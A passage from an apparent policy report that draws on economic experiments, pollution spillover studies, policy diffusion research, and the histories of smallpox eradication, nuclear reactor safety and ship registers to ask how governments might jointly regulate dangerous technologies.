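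Hurlstone and colleagues suspected that the single round mattered, since real governments can watch one another and may learn more about the danger as they approach it. In their experiment, 240 people at an Australian university played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, but before the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

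A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not restore cooperation. A warning that it lay between $108 and $132 increased contributions and made disaster less likely, but Hurlstone and colleagues did not find the reduction in disasters statistically reliable. The warning came after five rounds of wide uncertainty, when players had only five rounds left to make up the shortfall.

Accidents with a dangerous technology seldom have a known threshold. Each precaution makes disaster slightly less likely, as each extra chip does in a game with an uncertain threshold. The failures in the bottom rows of both tables are therefore a better guide to such accidents than the successes in the top rows. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that players contribute more when they fear crossing a threshold at an unknown point than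 when damage grows without one.

### Talking, and starting from an unfair position

Talking can help players more when they know the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and co-authors in which groups of six played ten rounds with a known threshold. For the first three rounds, the software made three "poor" players contribute the maximum and three "rich" players contribute nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still contributed much less than the poor.

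Other groups in that experiment could make non-binding pledges before the fourth and seventh rounds, and they were much more likely to avoid the disaster. The rich players used the pledges to show that they would make up for their late start, and the poor players were willing to trust them.

Milinski and colleagues tried to help groups in a different way, by adding a smaller target that they had to reach by the middle of the game. Contributions rose before the halfway mark, fell sharply, and rose again towards the end. The groups became only modestly more likely to reach the final target.

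These results suggest that countries that industrialised first, or that already run the most dangerous laboratories, could make an agreement easier by promising early to do more than an equal share. But the players in both experiments knew the total they had to reach.

### Letting the keenest team decide

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested Weitzman's free-driver model on 144 students in Bologna. They played in teams of two and chatted before each decision. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team played ten rounds against one other team, then fifteen in a group of six teams.

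Each team received 150 tokens a round. Producing a unit of cooling cost 4 tokens, and each team lost 10 tokens for every unit the total was above or below its preferred level. Two teams wanted a total of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. A total of 6 was best for the group and would have earned the six teams 716 tokens a round combined. But the teams that wanted 10 gained by producing more until the total reached 10, which would have left the group with 620.

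The teams produced 9.8 units on average and earned 82 per cent of the maximum possible. Those that wanted 10 did 86 per cent of the work.

Other groups could also produce negative units, up to 15 per team, to cancel somebody else's cooling. In theory this brings the total down to 6 but wastes much effort. The total averaged 5.97 but was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds. It was zero or less in about 23 per cent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 per cent.

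| Total the team wanted | Average earnings without cancelling | Average earnings with cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

All three kinds of team did worse when they could fight back, even those the free driver had harmed most. Their combined earnings fell to 34 per cent of what was possible. Wasted effort accounted for 22 percentage points of the loss, and swings in the total for the other 44. Abatayo and colleagues think that some teams held back to avoid escalation, which left the others unable to guess how much effort they needed to make. When only two teams faced each other, missing the best level cost them just 8 per cent.

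A government that cannot stop a neighbour's project may hope to counteract its effects instead. In this game, doing so caused more damage than the project itself, and counteracting an escaped organism may be impossible.

### Paying the free driver to hold back

The same researchers then tried the remedy that Coase's argument suggests, by letting some of the teams pay one another to produce less (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023, *Governing Climate Geoengineering*). The total sample grew to 264 students. Every offer was public and binding, so a team that did as asked was sure to get its money.

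A deal could have left every team better off. When the total falls from 10 to 6, each of the four teams that wanted less gains 40 tokens. The two teams that wanted 10 each lose 40 but save 8 in production costs, so together they need at least 64 to agree. No single team will pay 64 for a gain of 40. Two teams could split the payment and both still gain, but each of the four would rather let the others pay.

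In one version, any team could offer any other team from 1 to 150 tokens. In a simpler version, only the teams that wanted less could make offers, and they had to offer either 34 or 70 tokens and request a total of either 2 or 6. The two teams that wanted 10 shared the payments and received them only if both did as asked.

| Six teams, best total 6 | Average total produced | Share of possible earnings |
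|---|---|---|
| No payments | 9.8 | 82% |
| Any offer allowed | 9.5 | 85% |
| Short list of offers | 8.2 | 88% |

Free bargaining made no statistically significant difference. The short list removed about two-fifths of the excess production, which Ghidoni and colleagues attribute mainly to the smaller choice of offers. Many of the freely chosen offers would have left one side worse off, and the teams did not take up some of the good ones. Even with the short list, teams made payments only 28 per cent of the time in groups of six, compared with 48 per cent in pairs.

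The teams could not talk to one another, and talking might have helped two of them agree on who would pay. But unlike governments bargaining over a dangerous experiment, the teams knew exactly what each side wanted.

### An enforced minimum in the same games

None of these threshold and free-driver games had an authority that held every player to the same minimum standard of care, but their payoffs show what such a rule would have to do in each setting.

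If players in the number game could not pick less than 5, a group at that floor would earn $1.10 each instead of 70 cents. A player who broke the rule by picking 4 would earn only $1, so nobody would need to threaten a punishment. The floor would work by removing the fear that somebody might pick 1.

The chip game with an uncertain threshold is harder. If all ten players had to buy 20 chips, the group would certainly avoid disaster and each player would finish with €30. If each bought only the ten cheap chips and disaster followed, each would finish with €20. But a player who secretly bought ten while the rest bought 20 would save €10 and expect to lose only €2, an expected gain of €8. The rule would fail unless the expected loss from a fine or other penalty exceeded that gain.

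With a known threshold of 150, requiring 15 chips from each player would add little, because 18 of the 20 groups succeeded without this rule. It might have saved the other two groups if someone had checked purchases in time. These calculations assume that players respond to money and trust the enforcement, and an experiment would have to test both assumptions.

### From students to governments

Most of the players were students, and the stakes were small. Participants in Bologna earned about €20 for two hours. The number of people also makes some of the evidence look stronger than it is, because its strength depends on how many separate groups played. Barrett and Dannenberg's 400 students formed ten groups for each version of the game, and Abatayo and colleagues had only six groups of six teams for each version of theirs.

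No group had more than 16 decision-makers, while the world has nearly 200 countries. Adding players probably makes outcomes worse, since large groups did worse in the number game, and six teams did worse than two when they could cancel each other's cooling or pay each other to hold back. But a few countries may account for most of a particular danger, in which case a game with six players could be more realistic than one with 200.

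These games largely left out domestic politics. Two students who had to agree within a minute or two are a poor stand-in for a government that must satisfy companies, voters and an army. A minister may gain from a project that harms the country, or lose office for paying a foreign firm to stop one. But governments also have diplomats, months to negotiate, and ways to reward or punish each other that the students lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions and shared technical standards rather than relying on the fear of disaster.

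In the University of Bologna's *Solar geoengineering to cool the earth*, Marco Casari, one of Abatayo's co-authors, compares these experiments to testing a prototype aircraft in a wind tunnel, which can reveal design flaws. This is a reasonable defence of the negative results. If binding, public offers barely reduce free driving among six well-informed teams, we need some further reason to expect a treaty that relies on voluntary payments to work. The positive results are weaker evidence, because a plan that succeeds with ten students who agree on every fact may still fail among governments that dispute them.

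The experiments also don't expose players to ruin. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could lose €15 from money they had just been given, and it would be unethical to run a version in which they could lose everything. People might take far more care if their country's survival were at stake. They might also take less care, because disaster in the chip game was certain unless the group acted, while a dangerous technology may have a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe or much less.

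## Field data on border pollution and on learning between governments

Outside the laboratory, economists have to infer how governments treat outsiders from what those governments allow. Pollution is useful for this because it is measurable and rivers and winds carry it in a known direction. A government that disregards its neighbours should allow more pollution in places where it will soon cross the border.

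### Rivers that countries share

In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), the economist Hilary Sigman used United Nations monitoring data to compare international rivers with rivers that stay inside one country. She found signs of free riding in levels of biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of the oxygen that bacteria use to break down sewage and similar waste. She concluded that free riding may increase pollution substantially, but her estimates changed when she allowed for lasting differences between countries.

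Those differences are the main threat to the comparison. In a follow-up study, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (2002), Sigman had BOD readings from 291 stations, 96 of them on international rivers. More than half of the international stations she could analyse were in Europe, where countries are small and crowded. Land near a border may also have more people or different industries than land elsewhere. Comparing the same station before and after a border appeared would solve the problem, but the borders in her data did not move.

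Governments also supply much of the data, and an upstream country has a reason to report only its cleaner readings. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2009) looked for bias in the European Environment Agency's river records from 1965 to 2005 and found that countries reported less monitoring in basins under greater environmental pressure. They expected worse bias in data from poorer and less coordinated groups of countries. If the dirtiest water is monitored least, a study based on such records may miss some of the free riding.

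Sigman's follow-up tested whether countries pollute shared rivers less when they trade more with their downstream neighbours. Governments find it awkward to pay a neighbour openly to stop polluting, but they can offer a trade concession or a contract instead. Outside the European Union, her estimate implies that doubling the upstream country's trade with its downstream neighbour, as a share of its own economy, is associated with about 10 per cent less biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of organic pollution, downstream. She considered the effect small and not especially robust.

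Countries seem to build dams with the same disregard for outsiders. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found more major dams in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. Water treaties and multinational financing may reduce the effect. Lenders can set conditions before a dam is built. Countries that sign treaties may already get on well, however, so the treaties may not be the cause.

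### States that enforce a federal minimum

Sigman found a better test in American water law. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, every factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit with numerical limits based on federal standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues and enforces these permits until it authorizes a state to do so. States took over at different times, and seven still had not by 1995.

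Sigman (2004), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, compared water quality at the same place before and after the state upstream took control. She combined measurements of five common pollutants into a water quality index for each summer from 1973 to 1995, at 501 monitoring stations. The average score was about 60, which means the water was clean enough for fishing but not quite for swimming.

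After the upstream state took control, the index was 4 per cent lower downstream, with a margin of error running from about 1 to 7 per cent. Where a river forms the border, the index was about 6 per cent lower if at least one of the two states had control. This second result weakened under a different definition of which stations counted as close to a border.

States did not take over at random, so a state that took over in 1978 might have been changing in other ways that affected its rivers. Sigman addresses this by measuring the water in a different state from the one whose status changed. Water inside authorized states also did not generally get worse, as it would have if those states had become laxer about all pollution.

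Free riding should also make water deteriorate inside an authorized state as it nears the border, but Sigman found no such effect. Monitoring could have missed it if a state had moved its polluters into the last few miles, beyond its own last station. She checked this with 32 pairs of stations on either side of a border and found little support for it.

Federal standards left states plenty of room to free ride because the states set the actual limits in permits. Limits for sewage works of similar size differed by several orders of magnitude. States also carried out 81 per cent of inspections in fiscal year 1995. Arkansas refused to impose federal discharge limits on its municipal sewage works, and the EPA's regional office considered it unrealistic to take the programme back from the state. A minimum rule is therefore less effective when each jurisdiction enforces it on itself. This is a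 serious problem for an international rule, because a treaty organisation would find it even harder than the EPA to take over a member's inspections.

The damage was modest, however. Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream households at $17 million in 1983, while another study valued the Clean Water Act's total benefits at $11 billion a year. Her figure omits what downstream states spent on extra cleanup, so the full cost was higher. Even so, she did not think her results necessarily justified taking permitting away from the states, because their flexibility and local knowledge might outweigh the damage. She added that some free riding might be beneficial if federal limits required more cleanup than was worthwhile.

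In *Decentralization and Environmental Quality*, Sigman (2007) tested whether the same pattern appears across countries with more or less centralized governments. She found that more decentralized countries had more of the river pollution that travels far downstream. Her results for pollution that stays local were unstable. These findings are roughly what Oates and Schwab's model would predict.

### Redrawing the map in Brazil

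Brazil's municipal borders changed as the number of municipalities rose from 4,124 in 1988 to 5,507 in 1996, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026). This happened partly because federal subsidies encouraged districts to break away. Congress then made new splits much harder.

When a municipality splits, a stretch of river that used to run through its middle may end up just upstream of the border where the river leaves it. The monitoring station stays in the same place, but the people living downstream no longer vote for the upstream mayor. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used such changes to study 372 pairs of stations in Brazil's eight major river basins, with 5,989 quarterly measurements.

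In the field data, biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of organic pollution, rises by 1.5 to 3 per cent for every kilometre closer a river is to the border where it leaves a municipality. Compounded over ten kilometres, that is an increase of 16 to 34 per cent. The rise is steepest near the border, and each extra border between two monitoring stations adds about 3 per cent. Pollution should also rise more slowly once the river enters the next municipality, because that municipality's own residents live downstream, but the evidence for this is weaker.

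Zoning is the likely cause, because municipalities decide whether people may settle near the water in places without proper sewers. Satellite images of lights at night show more settlement along rivers in the downstream parts of municipalities. The Brazilian data are thus evidence of the shift towards the border that Sigman could not find in the United States.

Municipalities choose whether to split, and a fast-growing town might both split and pollute more. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compared only places that had split, using the fact that some splits moved the nearest border much further than others. They also allowed for separate trends along each stretch of river and checked that the pattern was absent before a split. These precautions make theirs the most convincing of the river studies, although people might still have drawn some new borders with future development in mind.

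Brazil already had national minimum standards, which municipalities could exceed, so the minimum did not remove the incentive to push pollution downstream. Lipscomb and Mobarak found smaller border effects where cooperation was easier, which they judged by looking at committees that bring together the municipalities in a river basin and at whether neighbouring mayors had compatible political affiliations. These results are more encouraging for bargaining than those of the geoengineering games, but a municipality on a river may have only a few neighbours to bargain with.

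### Smokestacks near the downwind border

In the United States, where a company builds a plant can determine which state's residents breathe its smoke. *Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) maps major air polluters and compares them with a control group of other industrial facilities. Their summary for a general audience, *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, describes the control group as solid-waste polluters. Companies may build both kinds of facility near a border to be close to a highway or to get cheap land, but the wind carries away only the air pollution.

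Air polluters were 22 per cent less likely to be near an upwind border than a downwind one, according to a university summary in College News Update, *Study finds air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017). The difference was greater for large plants that emit toxic chemicals.

It is unclear who is responsible. Monogan and colleagues found that the pattern was weaker in states with stronger environmental programmes and stronger in states that use incentives to attract heavy industry, which suggests that state policy matters. But an Indiana University release, *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017), reports that the pattern is also stronger where environmental organisations are more numerous, so companies may simply be avoiding local opponents. Monogan said in Vice's *Why Some of the Worst Polluters in America Sit on State Borders*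 that the team had never found a "smoking gun", only a motive and circumstantial evidence.

Waste facilities are also an imperfect control group. If air polluters need border rivers or ports more than waste facilities do, that need, rather than the wind, could explain some of the difference. Lipscomb and Mobarak could rule out such explanations more easily because their stations stayed in place while the borders around them changed.

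It hardly matters to the people downwind whether the state or the company chose the site. A company looking for a place with few objections will favour one where most of the people at risk live and vote elsewhere, even if no official intends the harm.

Local air standards are a poor defence against pollution that quickly crosses borders. *Downwind and Out*, a study of American power plants, finds that 50 to 75 per cent of their emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Several counties that break national air-quality standards receive substantial pollution from coal plants in counties that meet them. Revesz's complaint about tall smokestacks therefore still applies.

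### Whether states loosen rules to match their rivals

Competition for investment might weaken environmental protection even without any spillover. To test this, researchers examine how a state's enforcement responds to its competitors' enforcement. In a race to the bottom, a state should relax its enforcement when its competitors are laxer, but not tighten it when they are stricter. If it follows them in both directions, the states are influencing one another but not necessarily racing to the bottom.

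In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) studied how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules between 1985 and 2000. States clearly responded to their economic rivals but, as the political-science site Good Authority reports, not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom requires. Konisky's doctoral dissertation found that some states weakened enforcement in response to competition while others strengthened it. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, Konisky (2007) found that states one would expect to be more susceptible were no more likely to race to the bottom.

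With more data, Konisky has since reached a different conclusion. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of surface-mining and air-pollution rules and found robust evidence of the one-sided pattern. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The two studies cover different years and partly different rules, so their results may differ because states changed their behavior or because the researchers looked at different things. Either way, the older result is no longer a good reason to dismiss the race to the bottom in American environmental enforcement.

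States can also compete by promising not to exceed federal requirements. Many have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate emissions more strictly than federal statutes do. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when and how broadly states adopted these laws and found that economic competition between states drove their spread.

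These laws weaken a common argument for minimum rules, that jurisdictions remain free to try something safer. A state that wants to reassure investors can make the federal minimum its own maximum. The minimum then has to be good enough to serve as the actual rule, and there is less experimentation with stricter rules than supporters of the minimum expect. A legislature can repeal such a law, but doing so withdraws the reassurance it gave investors.

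All these studies are complicated by the fact that states respond to many of the same events. A recession or a new president may lead several states to inspect fewer factories in the same year, even if none is reacting to the others. Shared events are a less natural explanation for the one-sided pattern, because that pattern depends on whether a state is stricter or laxer than its rivals. But researchers still have to choose which states count as rivals, and a state may compete with Texas for refineries and with Massachusetts for drug companies.

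### How laws spread between American states

The laboratories argument depends on governments copying what worked and avoiding what failed. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracks 602 state policies over seven decades. Between 1950 and 2000, states were most likely to adopt policies already in place in nearby states or in states whose voters had similar policy preferences.

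We would expect this if states learned from those most like themselves. But ProMarket's account of the research mentions other explanations. Neighbouring states may match each other's spending because they compete, or they may adopt the same law because they have the same problem. Two states in the same drought may both restrict watering without consulting each other.

DellaVigna and Kim find that since 2000, party alignment has become the strongest predictor of which states adopt a policy. States mainly follow others aligned with the same party. ProMarket reports that this is true of both parties and across policy areas. States have also been adopting policies faster.

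Copying within a party may still involve some learning. A trial in a state with the same goals may be more informative than one in a neighboring state. Parties also share advisers and model laws, which can spread good ideas. But DellaVigna and Kim think learning and shared preferences explain the earlier decades better than the last two, when they see a sharp increase in the role of party control.

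If states now pay attention only to states run by the same party, fewer governments learn from each experiment. If 50 states were divided evenly between two parties that ignored each other, a successful experiment would be useful to 24 other states instead of 49. Faster copying can also reduce learning. If a law takes five years to show results and other states copy it after two, they copy it before they can know whether it works.

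Adoption data cannot establish how much any government learned, because they show that a state passed a law after another did, but not whether its legislators had seen evidence that the law worked. A stronger test would compare the spread of successful and failed policies, which would require a reliable measure of each policy's success.

DellaVigna and Kim also looked at which states come up with new policies, and found that measures of a state's administrative capacity did not predict more innovation. This is worrying for dangerous technologies, because the governments most willing to go first are not necessarily those best able to run a careful trial.

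### Policy trials in China

Strumpf's model assumed that a central government imposes one policy everywhere, but China's central government often tests a policy in selected places before deciding whether to extend it. *Policy Experimentation in China*, a Becker Friedman Institute summary of research by the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang, reports that they collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020.

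In the abstract of their 2021 working paper, Wang and Yang state that more than 80 per cent of the Chinese policy experiments they studied took place in sites that were better off than average. They attribute much of this to conflicting incentives between levels of government. The published version, *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025), also reports that local politicians put more effort into a trial than they or others can sustain when the policy goes nationwide, and that the central government does not fully allow for these biases when it interprets the results.

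An invented example shows how the errors build up. Suppose a country has equal numbers of richer and poorer counties, and a policy benefits each richer county by 5 and harms each poorer one by 3. Extra effort by officials adds 2 during a trial.

| Where and how the ministry tests the policy | Average gain it observes |
|---|---|
| A representative set of counties, ordinary effort | 1 |
| Only richer counties, ordinary effort | 5 |
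| Only richer counties, extra effort | 7 |

If extending the policy costs 3 per county, a ministry that relies on the last figure will expect a net gain of 4 per county, but the country will lose 2 per county. More trials in similar places would make the ministry more confident without correcting the mistake.

Choosing a richer site for a trial can be reasonable, because a poor county may lack the staff to run one at all. A ministry that knows this can give the result less weight, but it will be misled if it treats the favourable site as typical. Trials initiated by central ministries also don't necessarily show what happens when local governments choose their own experiments, since local governments may have different incentives.

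Tighter central control does not solve the problem by itself. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) used millions of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020 to trace how policies begin and spread. They found that individual officials drive much of the innovation and that competition influences which policies spread. Since 2013, a turn towards central control has reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. A ministry can run a badly designed trial and also stop localities from adapting the result to their own conditions.

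The bias Wang and Yang found would be hard to avoid in trials of a dangerous technology. A government would naturally hold the first trial in its best laboratory, with experienced staff and extra inspections. A long run without accidents there would be weak evidence that ordinary laboratories are safe. Testing a representative set of laboratories would give a less biased result but expose everyone to more risk. Governments could instead test the weaker sites without the dangerous technology, for example by checking whether staff follow procedures or whether a harmless tracer escapes.

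### From dirty rivers to rare disasters

Sigman could detect a 4 per cent change in water quality because she had 4,704 summer readings. Rare accidents provide far less data. Suppose 50 states had used a dangerous technology for the 23 years her data cover, and each state's yearly chance of an accident was 0.1 per cent with careful use, or 0.2 per cent if free riding doubled the danger.

| Accidents in 23 years | If states were careful | If free riding doubled the risk |
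|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 10% |
| One | 36% | 23% |
| Two | 21% | 27% |
| Three or more | 11% | 40% |

A record with one accident or none would fit either story. A doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for decades, even though it would be proportionally far larger than the change Sigman found in rivers.

The pollution studies show that officials and firms respond to where harm falls, sometimes even within one country that already has common standards. They do not directly measure how governments handle a small chance of catastrophe. The host of a dangerous experiment would face a similar temptation to let harm fall on others, but the river data do not measure how far the fear of sharing in a disaster would restrain it.

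Governments also have time to react to river pollution. Downstream states can measure the damage, complain and sue, as Tennessee did over a paper mill in North Carolina. Brazil began encouraging river-basin committees after it recognized the problem. If the first serious accident would be irreversible, governments would have to set up inspections and ways of settling disputes before they had comparable evidence that anyone was free riding.

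## Four case histories: smallpox, nuclear reactors, ship registers and pathogen research

Governments have sometimes agreed on common rules for dangers that cross borders. Smallpox was a disease that every country wanted to be rid of. Nuclear power and oil shipping are useful industries whose accidents can reach other countries. Research on dangerous pathogens may help to prevent epidemics, but a laboratory accident could start one. Unlike the laboratory games, these histories involve governments with voters, budgets and secrets, but nobody can rerun them under a different rule.

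### Smallpox

In 1967, smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, the last chapter of the World Health Organization's official history of the disease. Smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries or territories. Many governments lacked the health services to stop it, though none had chosen to run this risk. The industrialised countries had ended its spread at home by the 1950s, but travellers kept bringing it back.

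A country could protect itself by vaccinating its own people, much as Brooks's islander could build a dyke around half an island. The United States had not had an outbreak since 1949, but smallpox prevention still cost it about $150 million in 1968, including lost working time. Doctors there gave 14.2 million vaccinations that year, and nine people died of complications. No country could safely stop vaccinating while the disease survived anywhere, so eradication, unlike protection, followed the weakest-link rule.

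Exit helped smallpox spread between jurisdictions. Vaccinators had stopped transmission in what is now Bangladesh by 1970, but refugees returning after the war of independence brought the disease back in 1972. Refugees also helped carry it from Ethiopia to Somalia after the last Ethiopian outbreak in 1976.

The figures in the WHO history show why countries should have been eager to pay for eradication.

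| | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of vaccination, quarantine and care, about 1967 | $350 million | $70 million |
| Yearly loss of production from deaths | – | $1,000 million or more |
| Spending on the whole campaign, 1967–79 | $98 million | $200 million |

These are rough estimates. The first figure assumes a cost of only 25 cents per person outside the United States, and the $98 million covers all international contributions, most but not all of which came from richer countries.

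On these figures, the industrialised countries recovered their money in about 15 weeks. The developing countries paid twice as much and needed almost three years to recover it from savings on vaccination and care. The industrialised countries gained most in direct savings because they had been paying so much to keep out a disease they no longer had. A vaccination cost about $6.50 in the United States and 10 cents in a poor country. The developing countries gained far more in lives saved and production no longer lost.

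Barrett's *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) puts the world's benefits from eradication at more than 400 times the cost. With a return that high, countries in theory had little reason to free-ride, but raising the money was difficult. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, approved eradication in 1959 at the Soviet Union's suggestion but provided no special funds. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer working on eradication at headquarters and four or five in the field. The Assembly then accepted a budget of $2.4 million for 1967 by a very narrow margin.

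The two Cold War rivals gave much of the early help. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the full WHO history, the United States provided nearly all the international assistance in western and central Africa, and the Soviet Union supplied vaccine to Asia and parts of Africa. This fits the theory that a few countries with much to gain will pay for the weakest link. But until 1974 most gifts to WHO's voluntary fund were vaccine, and campaigns also needed cash for petrol, travel and repairs.

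WHO could not compel anyone to act. Instead, it used persuasion, sometimes appealing to a head of state when lower officials failed to respond, and paid costs that local budgets could not cover. A binding rule with penalties would probably have added little in countries that were willing to act but had no working vehicles.

The campaign is also one of the best examples supporting the laboratories argument. All countries shared the goal of zero cases, but each designed its own programme. Teams in western and central Africa discovered that they could stop smallpox by finding outbreaks quickly and containing them at once. WHO staff spread the method to other countries. Local experiments worked well here because a failed method only left a country with a disease it already had, and an organisation existed to compare the results.

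The last natural outbreak of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Other countries still had to be convinced that the disease was gone, since some governments had hidden cases in the past. WHO sent 22 independent commissions to 63 countries, at least two years after each country's last known case. Their members included sceptics, and most governments let them go anywhere and see any record. Governments could then stop vaccinating because they no longer had to take a neighbour's word that it was free of smallpox.

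In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus and was almost certainly the source of her infection. A rich country with good hospitals had briefly become the weakest link in smallpox control. Over the next few years, laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks or handed them over, until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Governments now have something close to a common world rule for this one pathogen, with WHO inspecting both sites and reviewing proposed research on the live virus.

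### Nuclear reactors

The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine happened during a safety test. If a power station loses its outside electricity, its cooling pumps need another source until the diesel generators start. The operators were testing whether the turbine could power the pumps while it slowed to a stop. They ran the reactor at very low power, where its design made it unstable, and had switched off some of its protections. Early on 26 April 1986, power surged out of control and explosions tore the reactor open.

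The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. On 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, detected radiation on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials established that it came from the east and asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening.

Soviet citizens suffered the worst harm from the Chernobyl accident. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. Fallout contaminated about a fifth of Belarus, which had no nuclear power station. It also reached most of Europe, and the British government restricted sheep sales from some upland farms until 2012. The Soviet Union belonged to no international treaty on nuclear liability and paid foreign farmers nothing, so their own governments compensated many of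 them.

Austria's experience shows that a country gains little protection by refusing nuclear power. Its voters narrowly rejected the technology in 1978, and a finished plant at Zwentendorf never opened. In 1986, Austria received some of the heaviest Chernobyl fallout in western Europe. Choosing a country without reactors did not protect a family, although moving out of a contaminated village did help.

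As with other accidents, the risks from separate reactors roughly add up. The harm varies with distance, wind and rain. The host usually suffers most, so it has more reason to be careful than the host in the 50-jurisdiction example. An accident also damages the industry elsewhere. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and their government closed the country's remaining plants. Operators responded in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants.

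Governments took only five months to agree on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, because notifying others places little burden on them. The convention requires a country to tell others promptly, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The warning gives neighbours time to hand out iodine tablets or keep cows indoors, but it does not make accidents less likely.

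Even so, a government can be reluctant to admit embarrassing facts. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to endanger health there. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. No country reported an accident, and the convention has no penalty for failing to report one.

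The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers civilian power reactors on land. It requires each member to have safety laws, a regulator separate from those who promote nuclear power, and emergency plans. It sets broad principles and leaves detailed technical limits to each country. Every three years, members submit reports on their own plants, and the other members question them at a meeting in Vienna.

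This peer review relies on embarrassment. A government that ignores criticism faces no fine or trade sanction, and nobody can order it to close a reactor. Under the convention, members should close plants they cannot make safe, but they may consider their energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date. Iran opened its Bushehr plant in 2011 and remained outside the convention for years afterwards.

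After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to help prevent large releases of radiation. The amendment would also have guided improvements to existing plants. Several countries with many old reactors, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. In 2015, the members settled for a nonbinding declaration of principles.

The European Union had more leverage. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria all operated Soviet-designed reactors that western governments considered too dangerous to keep and too expensive to upgrade to western standards. To join the EU, each country had to agree to close its plant, or part of it, and the EU helped pay for the closures.

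| Country | What it closed | When | Joined the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Both reactors at Ignalina | 2004 and 2009 | 2004 |
| Slovakia | Two reactors at Bohunice | 2006 and 2008 | 2004 |
| Bulgaria | Four of six reactors at Kozloduy | 2002 and 2006 | 2007 |

The EU's support for the three programmes came to about €3.8 billion by 2020. The closures also hurt the host countries. Ignalina supplied about three-quarters of Lithuania's electricity in its last full year, and after it closed the country had to import most of its power. In a 2008 referendum, an overwhelming majority voted to keep the remaining reactor open longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government closed the reactor on schedule.

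This is close to Caparrós and Finus's theory, in which the countries that want more safety pay the reluctant one. Membership made the offer much larger than cash alone could have, and the EU could release its money as the work proceeded. Ukraine had no prospect of EU membership at the time, but in 1995 the G7 group of rich countries and the European Commission promised it financial help in return for closing Chernobyl, where other reactors were still running. The last one shut down in December 2000.

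It is harder to say whether every closure was worthwhile. Bulgaria argued that it had already made two of its four reactors much safer, and international inspectors had praised the improvements. But Bulgaria was eager to join the European Union, which put it in a poor position to dispute the EU's judgement of the risk. Russia had no wish to join, so it modified its Chernobyl-type reactors and kept running them for decades.

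### Ship registers

Every merchant ship needs a nationality. The country that registers it, called the flag state, sets the rules on board and is responsible for enforcing them. Many registers accept ships whose owners and crews live elsewhere, and they compete for business through low fees, low taxes and flexible rules on hiring. Critics call these registers flags of convenience. A shipowner can leave a jurisdiction by filing papers while the ship stays at sea, whereas the households in Tiebout's model had to move.

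In March 1978, the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering in a storm, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. The ship belonged to an American oil company and flew the Liberian flag. Liberia had collected the registration fees, but French fishermen, oyster farmers and hotel owners suffered the damage. French claimants sued in Chicago, where the litigation lasted until 1992. The company could afford to pay, but not every shipowner can.

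The risks from separate ships add up, so each unsafe ship that leaves service makes the coast somewhat safer. But a country cannot tell the operator of a foreign ship on the high seas how to maintain the steering gear. It has far more power once the operator wants to bring the ship into one of its ports.

Several European maritime authorities were about to begin checking working conditions on foreign ships when the *Amoco Cadiz* was wrecked. Public anger led them to plan a broader scheme, and in 1982 fourteen of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. Their inspectors check foreign ships against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. The authorities can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious defects, and can ban repeat offenders. Ships whose flag states never signed the conventions get no easier treatment.

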